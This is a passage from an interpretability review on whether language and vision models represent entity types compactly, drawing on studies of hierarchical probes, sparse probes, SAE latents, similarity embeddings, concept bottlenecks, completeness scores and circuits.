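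| Domain | Items at each level below the root | Parent identified | With SVM | Parent changed | With SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 5; 22; 263; 27,971 | 68% | 55% | 67% | 58% |
| Research topics | 4; 25; 219; 4,464 | 52% | 36% | 35% | 20% |
| Persons | 6; 35; 224 | 89% | 63% | 65% | 32% |
| Organisations | 6; 21; 235 | 93% | 72% | 57% | 35% |
| Organisms | 6; 87; 461 | 72% | 55% | 57% | 28% |

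The item counts are from before the multiple-choice filter, which removed over half of the research topics for this model. For "parent changed", the researchers subtracted the old parent's vector from the child's activation at every layer and added the new parent's. An edit succeeded if the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one. The edit from baseball player to soccer player succeeded for Hank Aaron, but the edit from basketball player to tennis player failed for LeBron James.

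Some domains don't test entity types. Japan, for example, is part of Asia rather than a kind of Asia. People and organisations are closer to what a compact ontology needs. Their hierarchies have only 41 and 27 categories below the root, and the method assigned about nine in ten parents correctly. But this result measures how well the activations separate a list that the researchers put together. They had GPT-5 propose the people and organisations, then checked that each one existed in Wikidata, a public database.

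Separate maps for different levels can also each be fairly accurate without forming one consistent tree. The method placed the Chinese city of Leping in India and, one level up, in Eastern Asia. It classified the dolphin as a cetacean but put cetaceans under fish.

Accuracy and successful edits peaked when the inverse map kept roughly 150 to 250 directions. The settings chosen for the four models were 128, 160, 192 and 256, or about 4 to 5% of the layer's width. The number of dimensions isn't a count of types, because in Llama 3.1 8B, 160 dimensions have to separate the children of well over 160 countries. The subspace also differs between domains, and the five subspaces would take up 800 of the layer's 4,096 dimensions if none of them overlapped.

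Sakata and colleagues tested this by learning a map on one domain and using it on another. The map often still identified parents fairly well, but edits succeeded much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never. The method always starts from the new parent's own activation, so even a map from another domain may keep enough of the resemblance between parent and child to match them up. Edits may fail more often because they need the right directions to change the model's answer.

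The paper's main claim is that the domains nonetheless share a similar structure. The researchers compared them by treating each domain's parent vectors as a cloud of points and measuring how clusters and loops formed as they joined points farther and farther apart. The average difference between two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns sampled from ordinary text. Some of that gap may come from processing, because the parent vectors had all gone through a low-rank map and been scaled to the same length, while the nouns were represented by raw activations.

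### A taxonomy inserted during training

With natural categories, nobody knows exactly what a model's training data contains about each member. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, avoided this problem by inventing eight entities with nonsense names. They arranged the entities in a tree, with four pairs forming two groups of four, which together form the whole set. Each of the seven branching points has two invented properties, shared by every entity below it. Members of a pair therefore share six properties, members of the same group of four share at least four, and all eight share two.

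The researchers resumed training Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, from intermediate checkpoints. For 5,000 steps they mixed in sentences such as "bisder chubbles bragely", none of which named a category. These sentences made up about 2–4% of the tokens.

They then took the eighth-layer activation at the last token of each name and clustered the eight entities by similarity. The method pairs the entities so that the total distance within pairs is as small as possible, then joins the pairs in the same way. It recovered the whole tree in OLMo 2 1B and nearly all of it in Pythia 160M. It recovered the tree in neither model before the insertion. The method always produces a balanced tree, which is the right shape here. But eight entities can fill such a tree in 315 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. The published trees come from a single random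 seed. Over three seeds, entities that shared a deeper category had more similar activations on average.

The grouping also affected the models' predictions. Sobotka and colleagues taught the models an extra property of one entity in a pair. The models then gave that property a higher probability for the other entity in the pair than they gave properties taught for entities elsewhere in the tree. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text.

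The experiment makes it plausible that, for natural taxonomies, a network can learn to group things by kind without ever reading a category label, as long as the members of each kind share properties. It doesn't show that the network has a separate feature for each kind. Suppose an entity's vector were the sum of perpendicular directions, one for each of its six shared properties and one unique to the entity. The cosine similarity would be 0.86 within a pair, 0.57 between pairs in the same group, and 0.29 across groups. Clustering would recover the tree perfectly, even though the vectors would contain directions only for properties and individuals.

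Natural categories are also much messier. They overlap, have exceptions, and depend on the purpose of the grouping, so a whale belongs with cows in one context and with sharks in another. Facts about rare things come up far less often than the inserted sentences did, and in preliminary runs with sparser insertion, the models failed to learn even the individual facts. The models also lost the grouping within a few hundred steps once the insertions stopped.

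Unexpectedly, with the same inserted text, larger models extended properties along the tree less strongly than smaller ones, in tests from Pythia 70M to 2.8B and from OLMo 2 1B to 7B. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise each fact so quickly that they gain less from grouping the entities, and they found that larger Pythia models did memorise faster. In practice, larger models also train on more text, which may restore the grouping, but the result is a reason not to assume that they will have neater taxonomies.

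### Probes limited to a few neurons or latents

An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activation, so its success doesn't show whether the type has one dedicated unit or is spread over thousands. A *k-sparse probe* uses at most *k* units, which can be neurons or SAE latents. Gurnee and colleagues used these probes on more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They started with the neurons whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples, trained a probe, kept only the neurons with the largest weights, and retrained, reducing *k* from 256 to 1.

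One neuron was enough to identify some broad properties of a text, such as being in French, a patent, or written in the programming language Go. Most of these neurons were in the middle layers. The models used them at least to some extent. Fixing the French neuron at zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest.

In an early layer, three neurons each responded to the phrase "social security" and to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separated it almost perfectly from all the other word combinations observed. This is an example of superposition in a real language model, and a search for single neurons would have found no clean detector for the phrase.

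An improvement from *k* = 1 to a larger *k* doesn't always mean superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for the names of athletes in different sports, so a probe for "athlete" could succeed by adding up these narrower categories. A category such as "living female soccer player" could instead be the overlap of three separate features. The network wouldn't need a unit for the category itself in either case.

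Larger models also tended to represent facts about people and programming languages with fewer neurons, while the number for parts of speech and compound words changed little. Some features may instead take more neurons as models grow. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model could replace one neuron for words in capital letters with several, for abbreviations, shouting and so on, much as latents split in a larger dictionary.

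A single neuron can score very well as a detector of one category and still respond to other things. One neuron detected titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activity in the text. Most of the rest was section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to lower the score. The neurons for athletes responded to words about each sport generally, except the hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to Canada.

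If each SAE latent stands for a single feature, latents should suit sparse probes better than neurons do. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the separate question of whether latents are any better than the raw activation. They used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, including an athlete's sport, the New York borough of a place, and whether a headline had run on the front page.

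For each task, they chose the *k* latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them. The ordinary methods, which included a linear probe and a small neural network, used the full activation at the same point. The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes with more latents scored higher, and the main tests used 16 and 128 latents.

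Kantamneni and colleagues picked the best method for each task using separate validation data, as a researcher who doesn't know the test results would have to. They did this first with only the ordinary methods and then with latent-based probes added. In Gemma-2-9B, they switched to a latent-based probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. On average, latents also didn't help when labels were scarce, when one class was rare, or when some labels were wrong. They might have been more useful with scarce labels because a short list of meaningful units leaves less room for error.

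Latent-based probes often did worse when the test examples differed in kind from the training examples. For instance, they did worse at detecting whether a sentence mentioned a living room after the researchers changed the language. Ranking the latents by their written descriptions and keeping only the most relevant one helped on that task. But Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that recognising politicians among historical figures required all eight latents they had selected.

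They found that dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents gave probes of similar quality, while probes improved when more latents were active at once. So a list of latents 60 times shorter can be almost as good for detecting named categories, provided a probe can combine latents. But the tasks were mostly about fairly common categories, and many had nothing to do with entity types.

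### Reading a type and using it

A successful probe shows that a type is available in the activations, but its accuracy alone can't show whether the model uses that type. In Qwen3 14B, Sakata and colleagues identified the right parent for 80% of organisms, but only 12% of their edits changed the model's answer. A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model may use the type through directions that the method missed.

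In *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026) tested more strictly whether a model uses type information. One task covered 54 classes that individual things belong to, and a second task, about subclasses, covered 39. Each task had more than 1,000 subjects. They took part of the activation from a sentence about one subject and inserted it into the activation from a sentence about another. If that part contains only the type, inserting Australia's into a sentence about Amsterdam should make the model complete "Amsterdam is an instance of" with "country", but the model should still answer "the Netherlands" when asked which country Amsterdam belongs to.

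In Qwen3 4B and 8B, methods that learned a group of directions for the swap did better than methods that picked individual neurons or SAE latents. They could change the type, but they only partly avoided disturbing other facts about the subject. Spreading the change over several neighbouring layers and training explicitly to preserve the other facts separated the type from those facts more cleanly. Results varied considerably between classes. So the type affects the model's answers, but no one has yet cleanly isolated it from everything else the model represents about an entity.

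It may be wrong to expect complete separation, because an entity's type determines which other questions make sense. For example, asking which country something belongs to makes sense for a city but not for a country. If the network stores a type partly as a set of expectations about which questions apply, changing the type should change some of those expectations.

Probes also can't show that a list of types is complete. Each probe tests only for categories that someone chose in advance, so success on 54 classes doesn't show whether the model distinguishes 55 or 50,000. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for verbs, they found a neuron that fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones or on past participles in certain roles. No researcher would have put that category on a list in advance. None of these studies tested for completeness, which would require keeping only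 the directions for the listed types, discarding the rest of the activation, and measuring how well the model still predicts text.

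## Small feature sets that suffice for one task or domain

A small set of features is more likely to suffice if it only has to preserve one kind of prediction. If a classifier sorts photographs into ten kinds of object, each output takes at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits to state. A language model's continuation of an arbitrary text may depend on anything the model has learned.

### Similarity judgements

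In the *odd-one-out task*, a person or model sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. This means choosing the most similar pair, and the third object affects which similarities matter. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), a tomato and milk belong together if the third object is a table, because both are food, but they may not if the third object is wine, which has more in common with milk than the tomato does.

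In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both now several generations old, 4.7 million of these questions each. ChatGPT-3.5 got descriptions of the objects, and Gemini got photographs. The questions covered 1,854 everyday objects and about 0.44% of the possible triplets.

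The researchers then looked for a short list of numbers per object that would predict the answers. Their method gives each object *i* a list *x<sub>i</sub>* of 100 numbers, none of them negative. The predicted probability that the model pairs *i* with *j* and leaves out *k* is

$$P(i,j)=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}$$

Suppose the tomato, milk and wine each score 1.5 on a food dimension, milk and wine also score 1 on a drink dimension, and the table scores zero on both. Given the tomato, milk and the table, the formula pairs the tomato with milk 83% of the time. If wine replaces the table, it pairs milk with wine 58% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the model's actual answers as probable as possible, while a penalty on the scores' total pushes most of them to zero.

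Prediction stopped improving at about 60 dimensions. Du and colleagues kept 66 because an earlier study had found 66 for people, so the exact number is partly a matter of convenience.

| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices predicted | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Best possible, given inconsistent answers | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Share of the possible advantage over guessing | 74% | 74% | 91% |
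| Dimensions that are easy to name | 60 of 66 | 57 of 66 | 62 of 66 |

The second row is below 100% because neither people nor models always give the same answer to the same question. Du and colleagues divide the first row by the second and get 87%, 86% and 95%. But guessing would be right a third of the time, and subtracting that third gives the lower figures in the third row. The 66 dimensions therefore miss about a quarter of what is predictable in each model's choices. Since the curve had levelled off, more dimensions of the same kind would probably capture little of the rest.

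Many of the dimensions resemble entity types, such as food, animals and vehicles. Others are properties, such as hardness or being crowded together. Some types have several dimensions. ChatGPT-3.5, for example, has separate ones for vegetables and fruit, and for wild animals and livestock. The names are based on the objects with the highest values on each dimension, so they may fit objects with lower values less well. The dimensions still contain a lot of information about types. Using only an object's 66 values, a simple classifier chose the right one of 18 categories for 83% of objects with ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions and 78% with Gemini's, compared with about 10% by chance.

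Du and colleagues couldn't see the activations of these two commercial models. For open models, they compared the activations for three objects directly, took the least similar object as the odd one out, and fitted a short embedding to those choices. The embeddings were about 90% as accurate as the full activations. But a model's stated answers can differ considerably from its activations, so a good summary of the answers may be a poor summary of the activations. Over 48 objects, the correlation between similarities based on answers and similarities based on activations was 0.55 in Llama 3.1 and 0.38 in Qwen2-VL.

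The task also rarely requires fine distinctions. If 20 of the 1,854 objects were nuts, only about one random triplet in 3,000 would contain two of them. Giving every nut the same values in the embedding would therefore barely lower the score on this test, although the model can surely distinguish an almond from a walnut.

### Deciding through named concepts

A *concept bottleneck* is a layer that forces a classifier to decide using a list of named concepts. For a photograph of a bird, the network first computes an activation *z*, then scores concepts such as "yellow breast" or "long beak", and then chooses a species from those scores alone:

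$$c=W_c\,z,\qquad y=W_F\,c+b$$

Here *c* contains the concept scores and *y* contains the scores for the possible answers. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) found that these classifiers were about as accurate as ordinary ones on two tasks.

In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how few visual attributes a classifier needs to identify 200 bird species in photographs. They asked a language model for attributes that distinguish the species, then scored how closely each photograph matched each attribute using CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same space. They then searched for the most useful attributes. A linear classifier was 65.2% accurate with 312 attributes and still 60.3% accurate with 32, but its accuracy fell to 48.6% with 16 and 31.7% with eight.

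The classifier can separate 200 bird species using 32 attributes of birds because it combines them. Even eight yes-or-no attributes have 256 possible combinations, enough in principle to give every species its own.

The wording of the attributes mattered much less when the list was long. With 512 entries, Yan and colleagues found that random English words worked as well as the attributes from the language model. Performance changed little with 256 random words but dropped sharply with 64.

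Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove why this can happen. Let *w* be the weights of any linear classifier on an activation of *d* numbers, and let λ be the largest variance of the activations along any direction. If *k* random directions take the place of the concepts, the average squared error in reproducing that classifier's output is at most

$$\lambda\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2$$

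for *k* below *d*, and zero otherwise. Once there are as many random directions as the activation has numbers, their scores almost certainly determine the whole activation, and the final layer can use whatever it contains. Rounding the scores to yes or no doesn't fully prevent this. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that even yes-or-no concepts with random definitions predicted the answer better as their number grew.

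Testing a bottleneck therefore requires a short list of concepts and a comparison with random ones. Srivastava and colleagues measure the list's length by the *number of effective concepts*, the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight per class. The table compares three classifiers built on the same version of CLIP. Two use an average of five concepts per class, and the third, which uses Yan and colleagues' method, has five concepts in total.

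| Dataset | Classes | Named, 5 per class | Random, 5 per class | Named, 5 in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.6% | 67.6% | 53.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 65.7% | 29.5% | 14.6% |
| Birds | 200 | 60.4% | 25.4% | 3.6% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 59.7% | 18.0% | 3.8% |

With five concepts per class, the named concepts do much better than the random ones, so their content evidently matters. But five is an average for one class, just as the active count is an average for one input, and the total across all classes is far larger. The classifier for Places365, which has 365 classes of scene, uses about 0.2% of its possible weights. If each class uses five concepts on average, the full list has about 2,500. The methods in the table also learn concepts differently, but that is unlikely to explain why accuracy on birds drops from 60% to under 4% when all classes share a list of five concepts.

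On another network, already trained on the birds, five named concepts per class gave 75.8% accuracy, compared with 76.7% without a bottleneck. Random concepts gave 68.9%, so the named ones added only about seven points, which the comparison without a bottleneck would not have shown. Presumably the network had already separated the species so well that almost any set of directions could tell most of them apart.

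Researchers can't simply keep the top few concepts of a classifier that uses many. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class in three earlier systems, between 49% and 98% of the predictions changed. In their own system, which they had trained to use about five, 0.12% changed. A short list that works for a classifier trained to use it may therefore be poor evidence of how many concepts an ordinary classifier relies on.

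Recent results are mixed. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), learned concepts gave only marginally higher accuracy than the same number of random directions. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports reaching 90% of its full accuracy with at most 27 concepts on each of three image datasets. These datasets have only ten or twenty classes, so 27 concepts is more than one per class.

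### A score for completeness

Yeh and colleagues proposed a direct measure of how much of a model's ability a set of concepts covers, in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Cut a trained network at one layer, and score each input on the chosen concepts. Then train a small network *g* to turn those scores back into something the remaining layers can use, and run the remaining layers unchanged. The *completeness score* is

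$$\frac{A_{\text{concepts}}-A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{model}}-A_{\text{chance}}}$$

where *A*<sub>concepts</sub> is the best accuracy that any *g* can reach, *A*<sub>model</sub> is the intact model's accuracy, and *A*<sub>chance</sub> is the accuracy of guessing. The score is therefore the share of the model's advantage over guessing that the concepts preserve. Because the later layers are the model's own, the score measures what this particular model can do with the concepts. A newly trained classifier might do better.

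The score applies to a set of concepts as a whole. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, and each is present half the time, independently of the other. With either concept alone, the model can do no better than chance, so each scores 0, but together they score 1. Ranking concepts by their individual scores would therefore discard both.

High completeness doesn't show that the concepts mean anything, since *g* may be able to rebuild an activation from random directions. The same calculation for the network trained on birds gives 0.99 for the named concepts and 0.90 for the random ones. (The comparison is approximate, since those classifiers had a newly trained final layer.)

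*Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (2023) tried between 3 and 100 concepts in BERT, an early language model from Google, on the task of sorting news stories into four classes. A set of five concepts had the most effect on the model's predictions, while a set of ten recovered more of its accuracy. With 50 or 100, the method failed to train. The best number of concepts tended to rise with the number of classes, so these sets are small partly because the task has only four classes.

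### Circuits for single behaviours

A *circuit* is a part of a network that carries out one behaviour, such as writing "are" instead of "is" after "the keys to the cabinet". To find it, researchers choose a score, such as the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". They remove a feature by setting it to zero or to its average value, record how far the score falls, and repeat this for other features. The features whose removal lowers the score most form the candidate circuit.

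Researchers then remove everything outside the candidate circuit to test whether it is sufficient, and remove only the circuit to test whether it is necessary. They often report sufficiency in the same form as loss recovered, using the chosen score instead of the loss and the network with every feature removed as the baseline.

The size of the circuit depends on what replaces the removed features. If researchers replace them with their averages over similar sentences, the averages still contain what those sentences have in common, such as that a verb comes next, so the circuit needs no feature to supply this. Replacing them with zeros would remove that information, and the circuit might need more features.

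Early circuits consisted of neurons and other large components that often respond to several unrelated things. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from finer features that people can interpret. In one application, a person looked through the features behind a classifier's decisions and removed those that seemed irrelevant to the task, and the classifier then generalised better. This method requires a list of features short enough for a person to read. Each circuit may be small, but an automated method in the same paper found thousands of them, for behaviours that no one had specified in advance.

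Training can make circuits much smaller. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights, the connections between units, fixed at zero. For a set of simple tasks, the researchers pruned each model to the smallest circuit that could do the task. These circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar loss on general text. Removing only a circuit's units from the model severely impaired performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. More accurate circuits needed more connections.

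The result is encouraging for building models that people can inspect. It is weaker evidence about existing models, which were trained without this restriction. The tasks were also simple by design, and the ratio compares circuit sizes, not numbers of entity types. Adding up the circuit sizes does not show how much of the model the circuits cover because, as *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out, one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each.

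### A concept graph from a biology textbook

Restricting the subject matter can also shorten the list of features. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) looked for the features that Gemma uses for biology. They used two SAEs with about 65,000 latents each and ran the model on a biology textbook and, for contrast, textbooks on world history and geology. A single sentence could activate thousands of features, many of them for punctuation, formatting or general phrasing.

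Winnicki and colleagues shortlisted 30,000 features, favouring those that were more active in the biology textbook than in the others or concentrated in particular parts of it. They then used a language model to judge from example sentences whether each feature's description fitted, whether it belonged to biology, and whether it was distinctive. To link the remaining features, they divided the number of sentences in which both features of a pair appeared by the number in which either appeared.

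To make the graph readable, they also arranged the features in a tree based on their written descriptions. When too many features are active in a sentence, they can replace a whole branch with one labelled node, as long as none of the links recorded for that sentence connect features within the branch. The resulting graph shows a handful of named groups and the connections between them.

The graph follows the textbook's organisation quite well. When the graph is built from sentences, links between features from the same chapter make up 87% of the total link weight. Part of this agreement may come from the filtering, which favoured features concentrated in particular sections.

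This is close to what people hope for from a compact ontology, but Winnicki and colleagues didn't report how many features passed the filter or measure how much worse the model predicts with only those features. Its loss on new biology text would then probably rise a lot, because the filter removes features for grammar and punctuation.

The node labels can also be misleading. One latent described as "yellow" was linked to another for national parks because the sentences they shared were about Yellowstone. Winnicki and colleagues use such sentences to correct the link's label, but they build the tree from the descriptions, so the latent would presumably still end up under colours.

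### From one task to the whole model

Even if every task needs only a few features, the number the whole model needs depends on how much the tasks share. Suppose each task needs 20 features. In one model, every task draws its 20 at random from the same pool of 300. In another, each task draws 12 from a pool of 40 and also needs eight that no other task uses. The table shows the average number of different features needed as the number of tasks grows.

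| Tasks | All features from a pool of 300 | 12 from a pool of 40, plus 8 of its own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 150 | 119 |
| 100 | 300 | 840 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 8,040 |

A researcher who studied one task would see no difference between these models. After ten tasks, the model that eventually needs thousands of features would seem more compact. The researcher would have to study many more tasks to learn which model had a small ontology.

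Image classifiers provide some evidence that the total grows. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) used 4,523 concepts for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which may be more than necessary. When the researchers had a language model generate the concepts again, they got 4,380 concepts and almost the same accuracy (71.89%, compared with 71.95%), although the concepts behind particular decisions could be quite different. Merging lists from separate studies could therefore exaggerate the total, because two lists may describe the same distinctions in different words.

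Predicting ordinary text combines many tasks, so the losses measured earlier for whole dictionaries are a better guide to how many features are needed in total than any number of successes on single tasks.

Feature lists made for one task can also leave out the general types that an ontology is supposed to provide. If every image shows a bird, the concept "bird" can't help a classifier tell species apart. Similarly, the filter for the biology textbook selects features that are more typical of biology than of history or geology, so it is likely to exclude features for people, places and dates, which are common to all three subjects.
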